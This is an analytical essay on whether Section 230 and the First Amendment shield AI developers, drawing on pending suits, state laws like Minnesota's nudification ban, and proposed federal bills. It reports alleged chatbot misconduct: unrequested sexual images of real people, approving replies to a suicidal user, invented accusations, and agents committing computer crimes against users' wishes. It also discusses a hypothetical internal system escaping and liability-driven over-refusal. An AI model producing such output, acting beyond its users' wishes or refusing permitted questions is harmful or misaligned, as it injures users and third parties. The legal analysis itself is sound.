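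Two of the complaint's allegations would matter if xAI raised Section 230. The first is that Grok published the images from its own account, so xAI could not say that it had only given a tool to users who then posted the results. The second is that a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift in the app's "spicy" mode, without asking for nudity, and received topless videos. Courts may disagree about who is responsible when a user asks Grok to undress someone, but if the user did not ask, the software supplied the unlawful element and the user's request gives xAI no defense.

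The complaint bases its negligence and design claims on what xAI's competitors do. Google and OpenAI filter sexual material out of the data they use to train image generators, and companies commonly block suspicious prompts and hire outsiders to try to defeat their safeguards. Grok's published instructions, by contrast, placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless it was told otherwise. The competitors' practices are useful evidence that a safer design was feasible. The complaint goes too far in claiming that each safeguard would have prevented the images altogether, because determined users get past filters. But a plaintiff needs to show only that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the images of her.

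She would still need a tort that covers an image many viewers know is fake. Defamation fits poorly if nobody believes the picture is real. Minnesota's law on nudification tools, discussed below, addresses such software more directly.

### The First Amendment defense

The First Amendment could protect AI companies much as Section 230 protects platforms, because a judge can apply it at the start of a case. Character Technologies argued in a motion that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the motion and calls the precedents behind it a mountain. They include suits over songs, films and games.

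Conway was not persuaded that these precedents covered a chatbot. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, so Character Technologies could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

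*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory." In June 2025, FIRE filed a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urging an immediate appeal on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The criticism is fair to the extent that it is hard to recognize a right to receive speech while doubting whether there is any speech to receive.

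Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate any person's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, answered that without protection a government could allow chatbots to recognize only marriages between people of the same race. Her example shows that Bergman's argument goes too far, because people have an interest in reading a chatbot's answer about marriage whether or not anyone thought of the words first.

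First Amendment protection for chatbot output would not necessarily defeat all tort claims. Defamation law already operates within the First Amendment by requiring fault, and a claim about missing age checks need not depend on what the chatbot said. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, adds that some speech has no protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Calvert argues, however, that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the output met the strict test for incitement.

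Volokh, who would protect chatbots, gave Bloomberg Government the example of *Romeo and Juliet*. He does not want juries deciding whether its romantic portrayal of teenage suicide was unreasonable. His concern is serious if a negligence rule covers everything a chatbot writes, because companies would then have reason to block fiction, history and frank conversations about depression. But a user may have told the chatbot minutes earlier that they intend to die, whereas Shakespeare did not know who was in the audience. A rule limited to help with a suicide or a crime that the user has disclosed would cover the worst allegations in these cases without requiring juries to judge the play.

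The First Amendment defense has also come up in the Florida State case, where Joshi has told the court that it does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The First Amendment ordinarily protects facts about when a building is busy, so OpenAI has a better argument for providing those facts than it would have for providing a personalized murder plan.

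### The states' deception suits

State governments have found a way around several of these obstacles. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and others by assuring them that its products were safe when it knew of serious dangers. Their evidence includes the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

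Florida sued OpenAI in June under Florida's law against deceptive practices. The state attorney general alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations and careless release of ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors.

Section 230 offers little defense to such claims because the statements are OpenAI's own, like Yolo's promise to unmask bullies. The states also do not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, and consumer-protection laws often let a state seek penalties without proving that a particular answer caused a particular death. New Mexico won its case against Meta on a similar theory.

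Claims based on a company's statements are likely to be weakest where those statements were vague. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints also object to OpenAI describing ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". The Ninth Circuit found Grindr's promise of a "safe and secure environment" too general to enforce, and OpenAI can argue the same about its phrase. An age rating or a numerical pledge about computing power is more specific, so a court can compare it with what the company did.

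Some of the allegations concern the actions of AI agents. The states raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Section 230 would not apply to an agent that breaks into a company's network, even if a user had written all of its instructions, because breaking into a network is not publishing.

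### Why companies may leave Section 230 out

The companies do not appear to have explained why they rarely raise Section 230, a defense that platforms raise almost automatically. The most likely reason is that they expect to lose. They would have to show that someone else provided the chatbot's answer, which is hard to do when the answer is an invented accusation or a reply to a suicidal teenager. A loss would also give later plaintiffs a ruling to cite. Google and Meta risk more than OpenAI, because a judge who rejects the defense for a chatbot might write an opinion broad enough to threaten protection for search results or AI summaries of users' posts.

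Raising Section 230 can also complicate a company's First Amendment argument. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected expression will struggle to argue that somebody else provided them. It can instead rely on its users' right to receive the answers without saying who wrote them, as Character Technologies did. Defendants may also plead inconsistent defenses. But a judge who has been told that an answer is "information provided by another" may be less willing to see it as the company's speech.

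Public opinion probably matters too. On the day it answered the Raines' complaint, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), promising to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". Arguing that Congress gave the company immunity, whatever its chatbot said to a child, would be hard to reconcile with that promise. It could also lead Congress to respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

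Companies can also win without Section 230. OpenAI defeated Walters's claim under ordinary defamation law, but the litigation took about two years, and Section 230 might have ended it sooner if it had applied.

A defendant that leaves Section 230 out of its first motion can usually still plead it in its answer, as OpenAI did in *Raine*, and ask for a ruling after discovery has shown where the output came from. Google could do the same in *Starbuck*, but it would need to find a source for the accusations, and Starbuck alleges that the chatbot made up both the accusations and its sources.

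## Whether the reasons for the immunity hold for AI developers

Even if Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, Congress could write an immunity that does. The case for doing so depends on whether the reasons for protecting platforms also apply to companies that build models. Defenders of the immunity usually give five reasons: platforms carry too much material for anyone to review, the threat of lawsuits makes services delete lawful speech, liability punishes services that moderate, the victim can sue the author instead, and a young industry needs protection to grow.

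### The volume of material

*Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) argues that a duty to check everything users post would put an "insurmountable" burden on platforms. However, Hamdani (2002) points out in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that a liable service does not have to monitor posts and can pay for the harm instead if that costs less. Monitoring has also become much cheaper. Spier and Van Loo (2025) note in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that Facebook disables over a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means. But software that detects fake accounts cannot determine whether a post accusing a dentist of reusing a needle is true, so the volume of posts still makes claims of that kind burdensome to check.

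Like forum posts, a chatbot's answers reach users before any employee reads them. But thousands of people write a forum's posts, and correcting one does nothing about the others. A chatbot's answers all come from the same model, so a developer that makes it less likely to invent criminal records does so for every user at once. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* describes several methods that developers could already try in 2023, such as comparing a summary with its source to catch added claims, filtering answers through a second model, or training a model to decline when it is unsure. All had weaknesses. A small change to the prompt could defeat some of them, repeated checks made answers slower and more expensive, and training on human feedback made models worse at judging their own certainty. With so many answers, it is unreasonable to expect every one to be right, but their number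 is a poor reason to excuse a developer from improving the model.

### The removal of lawful speech

In *Zeran*, Wilkinson feared that services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Hamdani gives the economic reason. A web host that charges a flat monthly fee loses nothing when it deletes one photograph from a customer's site, while the customer and the site's visitors lose whatever the photograph was worth to them. Universities have a similar incentive. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using its network to reach Napster, a file-sharing service. The music was valuable to the students but not to Yale, which immediately blocked Napster.

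Suppose a patient complains on the town forum about a dentist's work. The post is worth $50 in total to people choosing a dentist, and the forum earns $1 from the ads beside it. There is a 2 percent chance that the post is false and does $1,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $20. The post should stay up, because its benefits of $51 exceed the harm. But if the forum has to pay for the harm, it will delete the post, because it can expect to lose $19 by keeping it.

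Spier and Van Loo use an example in which hosting someone's content gives users a benefit of 15, earns the platform 30 and harms others by 40. The content is worth keeping, but a platform that must pay 40 to earn 30 will remove it. They would reduce the damages to 25, which is the harm minus the users' benefit. The platform would then keep this content, but it would still remove content that did the same harm and earned it only 10. The present immunity in effect sets damages at zero, so the platform has no legal reason to remove either. The formula works in theory, but a court would have to estimate what a post was worth to thousands of users, and the victim would recover less than they had lost.

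Negligence, one of the remedies Hamdani proposes, avoids that calculation. The forum would pay damages only if it had skipped a precaution worth its cost, such as reading a detailed complaint from the dentist. It could leave other posts up without being liable for falsehoods that a careful review would miss.

### What happened after the 2018 exception

The sex-trafficking exception of 2018 offers a partial test of these predictions. The best evidence of over-removal dates from before the law took effect. On March 23, two days after the bill passed the Senate, Craigslist closed its US personals section instead of trying to separate the ads for paid sex from the rest. According to Zeng, Smith and Danaher, in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, ads for paid sex dominated the section, but people who were only looking for a date lost it too.

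It is less clear whether the exception reduced trafficking. Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision against one platform, and that by March 2021 no court had awarded a victim damages under it. Many sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to obtain. But GAO could not attribute the changes in the market to the law or to the Justice Department's seizure of Backpage, which came five days before the law took effect. A GAO official told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after three years.

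Zeng, Smith and Danaher tried to measure the effect of the two shutdowns by comparing cities where people had used Backpage and Craigslist heavily with cities where they had used them less. They found no effect on reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. Within a month, advertisers had largely moved to other sites. The study evaluates the shutdowns, not the law as a whole, and reported cases are an imperfect measure of a hidden crime. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a later conference draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, used prices instead. Prices for the youngest group of sex workers rose 7 to 17 percent relative to those for older groups, which could mean that traffickers were selling fewer minors. This evidence is indirect because the ages came from customers' reviews, on sites that did not allow ages under 18.

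There is also evidence of harm to people the law did not target. *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (Shah, 2026) cites a survey of 98 sex workers conducted after Backpage closed. Of those surveyed, 73 percent said they were less financially stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and activist networks, so the survey cannot show how common these experiences were.

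Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* calls the exception a "cautionary tale". The most relevant lesson for AI developers comes from Craigslist, whose response shows that a company facing uncertain liability for one category of material may drop the whole category. A chatbot maker could do the same with questions about medicines or self-harm, and users might turn to a model with fewer safeguards, as advertisers turned to foreign sites. But the 2018 law targeted people who knowingly assisted trafficking and threatened some of them with up to 25 years in prison, so it is weaker evidence of how companies would respond to an ordinary duty of care.

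### The same sum for a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The answer is worth $5 to the user, and the developer earns two cents from it. One such answer in 100,000 is wrong in a way that causes a $200,000 injury, so the expected harm is $2 per answer. The developer could spend $100,000 on extra training that would prevent three quarters of these errors. These figures, like those for the forum, are invented to illustrate the incentives.

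| | Forum post | Chatbot answer | Chatbot answer after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| Company's revenue | $1 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Expected harm | $20 | $2 | $0.50 |
| Net benefit to everyone, before training costs | $31 | $3.02 | $4.52 |
| Company's gain or loss if it pays for all harm | –$19 | –$1.98 | –$0.48 |

A developer that has to pay for all harm will make its model refuse to answer, with or without the training. The warning that liability would cause over-refusal is correct for that rule.

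Unlike the forum, which cannot make a patient's complaint more accurate, the developer can reduce the expected harm. If the chatbot gives ten million of these answers a year, the training prevents $15 million of harm for $100,000. Full immunity would give the developer no legal reason to pay for it. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe damages if it skipped the training. If it did the training and no other precaution was worth the cost, it would owe nothing for the remaining errors. Its revenue of $200,000 would cover the training, so it would still answer the question.

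That result depends on courts applying the rule accurately. If juries wrongly blamed the developer for one in ten of the remaining injuries, it would expect to pay five cents for each answer that earned it two cents, and it would again refuse to answer. Legal fees would add to the loss. Spier and Van Loo acknowledge that it is hard for a generalist judge to decide what a reasonable platform would have done. They also cite James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang, who argue that negligence and strict liability can both lead platforms to remove too much content.

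*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, suggests that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company that deploys AI at fault just so that a victim can collect damages. But jurors who know that a teenager died may still overestimate how easily the developer could have foreseen the death.

Refusing to answer can also cost a developer more than deleting a post costs a host, because the person who wants the answer is often a paying customer. If one refusal in a thousand led a subscriber to cancel a $240-a-year plan, each refusal would cost the developer 24 cents on average. The developer would then answer even if its expected liability for someone else's mistake was five cents per answer. Hamdani expected incentives to vary in this way. An auction site that takes a share of each sale loses money when it removes a listing, so its interests are closer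 to its sellers' than Yale's were to its students'. Developers have less of this incentive to answer people who use free chatbots, or questions on subjects that few subscribers would cancel over.

### The penalty on moderation

Under *Stratton Oakmont*, deleting some posts made Prodigy liable for the rest. Spier and Van Loo think courts should ask what a service could have prevented, not what it had done in the past.

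Removing its filters would not make an AI developer a mere distributor like CompuServe, because its model writes the answers either way. In a negligence case, the filters are evidence of care. This reason for the immunity therefore hardly applies to AI output, with one exception. A developer that scans conversations for signs of danger will have a record of dangers it detected and failed to act on, and plaintiffs can use that record against it, as the Raines can use ChatGPT's referrals to crisis services. Courts could reduce this penalty for scanning by asking what a careful developer would have detected, so that a company could not improve its position by scanning less.

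Section 230 may distort safety decisions. Henderson and colleagues expect that a system is more likely to be immune if it only quotes other people's text than if it paraphrases. That would give developers a reason to prefer quotation even where it is more dangerous, as with the medical page that told readers what not to do during a seizure.

### Whether there is anyone else to sue

The Volokh Conspiracy quotes *Zeran*'s explanation that Congress chose not to impose tort liability on "companies that serve as intermediaries for other parties' potentially injurious messages". The author of the message remained liable, but this often does little for victims because many authors are anonymous, as in *Zeran*, or have no money. Perry and Zarsky have proposed "residual indirect liability" for anonymous defamation, under which a platform would be liable when the victim has no practical way to reach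 the speaker.

If a model makes up an accusation, there is no human author to find. Volokh, quoted by Brown, warns that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Many suits over suicides also have no human author to find. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT responded approvingly when he told it that he was about to end his life. The only other participant in that conversation was Shamblin himself. Of the five reasons, this one fails most completely for AI developers.

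This argument is more convincing when a user deliberately uses a model to hurt someone else. Vandana Joshi, for example, is suing both the accused gunman and OpenAI. But few people who commit such crimes can pay for the harm, and Spier and Van Loo regard a wrongdoer's inability to pay as a strong reason to make a platform liable.

### Protecting a young industry

Congress wanted a free market online, and *Rebooting Internet Immunity* calls the statute an "astounding success" by almost every account. Spier and Van Loo reply that Congress was poorly informed, because economists had not yet studied platforms. They compare the immunity to the protection that manufacturers had from at least 1842 until the rise of strict liability in the 1960s. In the 1842 case, an English court held that a coachmaker was not liable for a postal worker's injuries. They also cite a study of medical devices by Alberto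 Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that liability could increase demand for new technology, because buyers wanted safer products to protect themselves from lawsuits. On average, this effect was larger than the discouragement to inventors. A hospital might choose a medical chatbot for the same reason, but a teenager seems less likely to choose a companion app that way.

The strongest evidence that market pressure could replace liability would be users abandoning dangerous products without help from the courts, as they sometimes will. But a chatbot may defame a dentist who is not its customer, and Spier and Van Loo point out that a platform has little financial reason to protect people outside its network. Users may also underestimate risks to themselves, especially if they find it hard to stop using the product.

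Liability does not necessarily increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other businesses. Making the supplier liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for that investment. Either effect can be larger. In one version of the model, the supplier raises its fees to cover the liability, and safety investment does not change.

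*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favors placing liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, and warns that companies facing no liability will invest too little in reducing harm. If a clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the developer may be best placed to correct the model's medical errors, and the clinic may be best placed to stop the chatbot from answering medical questions. A negligence rule can make both liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* would go further and let the victim collect the whole award from any negligent party, in case another is insolvent.

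The effect on small companies is the best argument for caution. Brown expects some of them to decide that the legal risk is too great, which would leave their customers to larger rivals. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* concedes that liability could slow smaller developers but considers the gain in safety worth it, a judgment that polling jurors can't confirm. Even a careful company with thirty employees could go bankrupt defending a suit that Google could easily afford. This is a reason to make cases cheaper to resolve or to limit small firms' exposure, but a much weaker reason to protect Google.

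### Safe harbors and other intermediate rules

A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for developers that accept oversight by private certification bodies. The safe harbor would block tort suits over users' misuse of a model, but not claims under consumer-protection or civil rights statutes. It would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a system running internally escaped and attacked someone's computers.

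Some variants of the proposal would end full protection in large disasters, perhaps at $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that level, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

It is difficult to decide what counts as misuse. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran (2026) objects in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that a chatbot's design and its user's input both shape the output, so it will often be unclear which of them failed. OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. Under a safe harbor for misuse, a company could turn that argument into a complete defense by writing strict terms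 and doing little to enforce them. A law could avoid this by defining misuse as deliberately getting around reasonable safeguards, the situation in which Jess Miers finds liability hard to justify.

A notice rule like the one for copyright would suit some defamation cases. Spier and Van Loo suggest it for platforms where independent detection is difficult. It would work less well for chatbots, which are harder to correct, but it could require the developer to try to correct them, perhaps by blocking a specific accusation about a named person.

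The James Madison Institute warns against liability that acts as a "de facto prior restraint", meaning that companies suppress lawful answers in advance. A rebuttable presumption of care addresses that concern better than full immunity. In the medicines example, the developer refused because a jury might wrongly blame it even if it had done the training. The presumption would reduce that risk and still give the developer a reason to do the training. If the developer had ignored a specific warning, as Robby Starbuck says Google did, the plaintiff could use the warning to rebut the presumption.

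## Bills and laws on AI liability and Section 230

Congress has not amended Section 230 to address AI. Since 2023, members have introduced bills to deny Section 230 immunity to generative AI, to repeal it for everyone, and to give some developers a new protection. State legislatures have moved faster, and litigation over Minnesota's law on AI-made nude images has already reached a federal appeals court.

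### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced *S. 1993* in the U.S. Senate on June 14, 2023. The bill would have added an exception to subsection (e) of Section 230, alongside those for federal crimes and intellectual property. Section 230 would no longer have limited any claim or charge against a service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Services would have kept their protection under (c)(2)(A) for removing material in good faith.

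The bill defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. According to Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as dead.

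The wording is broad. The exception can apply when the conduct "involves" generative AI, even if the AI did not write the offending words, and a system can meet the definition because of what it is able to do, even if it did not do so in the case at hand. Suppose a patient falsely posts on the town forum that a dentist reused a needle, a search engine shows a link to the post below an AI summary, and the dentist sues the search company for defamation.

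| What the dentist sues over | Section 230 today | Under the 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| The summary makes up a second accusation | Probably no protection | No protection |
| The summary accurately reports the patient's post | Probably protected | No protection |
| A generative model ranks the post first but writes nothing about it | Protected in most courts | Probably no protection |
| An older program ranks the post first, below a harmless summary | Protected in most courts | Probably protected |

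The bill would have made little difference in the case of the invented accusation, which is presumably the case its sponsors had in mind. It would have changed the result for the accurate summary, where the false statement came from the patient. The third row matters most to ordinary platforms. A company that uses a language model to interpret queries or sort posts would be using a system "capable of" writing, so it could lose its protection for links and posts that the model only ranked. A judge might avoid that result by reading "involves" narrowly, but the search company could not rely on that.

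A coalition letter signed by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the definition could also cover autocomplete, autocorrect and spellcheckers. That is plausible for tools built on language models, but less so for a simple spellchecker, which picks words from a dictionary and produces nothing "novel".

A narrower bill could apply only to claims over content that the service's own system generated. The ranked links would then stay protected, but the accurate summary would not. If the bill also required the system to have contributed what made the content unlawful, the summary would be protected too, but the rule would be roughly the material contribution test that courts already use. Such a bill would not change many results, but it would spare plaintiffs years of argument over whether the test applies to AI.

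### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley's next proposal, with Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would create a new claim instead of removing a defense. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced on September 29, would treat every AI system as a product and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue its developer in federal court. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, or for breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

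Several of the act's provisions address arguments that AI companies have made in court. The act would define a chatbot as a product. The chatbot's "design" would include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors," so a developer could not argue that nobody had designed the chatbot to encourage a suicide. Terms of use could not waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability. The act would also presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18, which would make it harder to excuse a missing warning.

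Under the bill, a plaintiff in a negligent design case would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to the strict liability claim. If courts apply it only to negligence, plaintiffs could easily avoid it by suing under strict liability instead.

Businesses that deploy someone else's model would generally be liable only if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If a clinic's chatbot ran on a model from a bankrupt startup, an injured patient could still recover damages from the clinic.

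The definition of an AI system is even broader than the one in the 2023 bill. It covers any software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions" and uses "algorithmic or computational methods", whether or not it learns from data. This easily includes a social media feed or a search engine without any AI summary. Because the bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, the dentist could try to sue by claiming that the ranking of the patient's post was a product defect.

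The search company could still invoke Section 230, which the bill doesn't mention. Courts apply (c)(1) to federal claims as well as state ones, as the Second Circuit did in *Force*, and they are reluctant to find that a later law has implicitly repealed an earlier one. Platforms would therefore probably keep their defense for recommending users' posts, while chatbot makers would face the new duties and Section 230 probably wouldn't cover their output. That division may be sensible, but the sponsors have left judges to work it out. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* shows no progress beyond introduction.

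### Repeal

Ten senators, five from each party, introduced a bill on December 17, 2025, to abolish Section 230 immunity. The Decoder's *New bipartisan bill threatens to sunset key internet platform protection law* had reported a plan for Section 230 to expire on January 1, 2027, but the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal the section two years after enactment. The bill had not reached the Senate floor by spring 2026, according to a student report from Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

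A day before the senators acted, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill with a similar purpose. Her announcement, *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), describes the bill as a way to force Congress to reform the law. A deadline would pressure platforms to accept a compromise, but if Congress missed it, the immunity would end with nothing to replace it.

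Repealing Section 230 would change little for chatbot makers, because it probably doesn't protect them now. It would matter far more to the company that runs the town forum. State courts would have to decide again whether to treat a forum like a library, as in *Cubby*, or a newspaper, as in *Stratton Oakmont*, and they could disagree. Repeal would also end the good-faith protection for removing posts, which Hawley's 2023 bill would have kept.

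### Protection for developers

The main federal bill to limit AI developers' liability is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, what its limits are and what instructions govern its behavior. The developer would lose the protection for reckless or willful misconduct. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

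Under the bill, if a pharmacist relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about two medicines, the patient could sue the pharmacist for malpractice but not the developer. If the patient had asked the chatbot herself, the bill would not protect the developer. The bill thus follows one of the reasons for Section 230, that the victim can sue someone else. The bill's weakness is that the pharmacist cannot correct the model.

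On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models." The recommendation is part of a framework that asks Congress for a single national standard on AI development. Tran explains that states could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework is a set of proposals, not a law, so defendants cannot invoke it in court.

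Unlike Section 230, which depends on who provided the content, the proposed rule would depend on who broke the law. In the pending lawsuits, OpenAI could use such a rule against Vandana Joshi because the accused gunman committed the crime, even though OpenAI's software wrote the answers she complains about. The rule would not help OpenAI against Adam Raine's parents, since suicide is generally not a crime. xAI could blame the users who asked Grok to undress real people, but not the user whose request for pictures of Taylor Swift never mentioned nudity.

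Tran expects the recommendation, if Congress adopted it, to affect state legislatures before it affected courts. A narrow design rule, such as a required protocol for users in crisis, would probably survive. A duty to keep monitoring how people use a model would be less likely to survive, because a developer could argue that it penalizes the developer for what users do. States might respond by writing more precise rules or by regulating less.

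### California's two statutes

California enacted two laws in October 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another person. OpenAI could still make most of its arguments in *Raine*, because they concern Adam's history and conduct rather than ChatGPT's autonomy.

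AB 316 bars a defense in state tort law that resembles the Section 230 argument that the model itself is the other information content provider. That argument fails under Section 230(f)(3). AB 316 does not address Section 230, and a state could not remove that federal defense.

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) regulates companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship. Tran summarizes its main duties as crisis-prevention protocols, disclosures, and measures against sexually explicit content involving minors. For example, an operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. They can point to a specific precaution that the legislature required, which settles part of the duty question that Megan Garcia had to argue from general tort law.

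### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota chose a stricter rule for software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Three women told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had used such software on photographs of them and dozens of others. One had missed two months of work and gone into debt. According to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), 197 legislators supported the bill and one opposed it. The governor signed the law on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

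Minnesota's nudification law bars companies from letting anyone "access, download, or use" a website, app or program to nudify an image. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the law's definition of nudifying, which is altering or generating an image so that it shows "an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. Penalties can reach $500,000, and Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that victims can sue for damages.

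xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, describes its objection that a company is liable whether or not it knew of or intended the result. Fortune (2026) reports the company's further complaints that the law has no safe harbor for good-faith efforts at prevention and covers images to which the person consented.

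The objection about consent is a good one, because the definition doesn't mention it. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law could therefore apply to someone who edits a picture of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one. Strict liability is easier to defend as a way of making companies pay for harm, but at $500,000 for each use, a company that blocked nearly every attempt could still owe millions. Its safest response would be to disable image editing for everyone in the state, and xAI told the court it would have to restrict those features. A negligence rule, or a defense for companies with effective safeguards, would give companies less reason to do so.

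The US Justice Department argued in a statement filed on August 18 that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification app law while xAI's lawsuit proceeds. He found that xAI had shown no irreparable harm and had waited almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

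The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold on October 2 (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but it doesn't show which argument persuaded the judges. The appeal was still under way in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it might settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

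### Whether Section 230 could override these laws

xAI appears to rely on the First Amendment alone. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists no other legal theory. X Corp., the social media company that Elon Musk also controls, took a different approach in 2025 when it challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) reports that X invoked both the First Amendment and Section 230.

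X had the more natural Section 230 argument, because its users post the deepfakes. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, said in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that only the federal government can regulate platforms in this area. That claim is too broad, even for users' posts, because Section 230(e)(3) lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230. Judge Laura Provinzino nevertheless threw out X's Section 230 claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. That ruling may have discouraged xAI from making the same argument, though the company does not seem to have explained why it didn't. The rest of X's challenge continues, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* describes the state's argument that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

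To win under (e)(3), xAI would have to convince a court that the nudification law is "inconsistent" with Section 230. It would therefore need to show that its users, not xAI, provided the images and that the law punishes xAI for publishing them.

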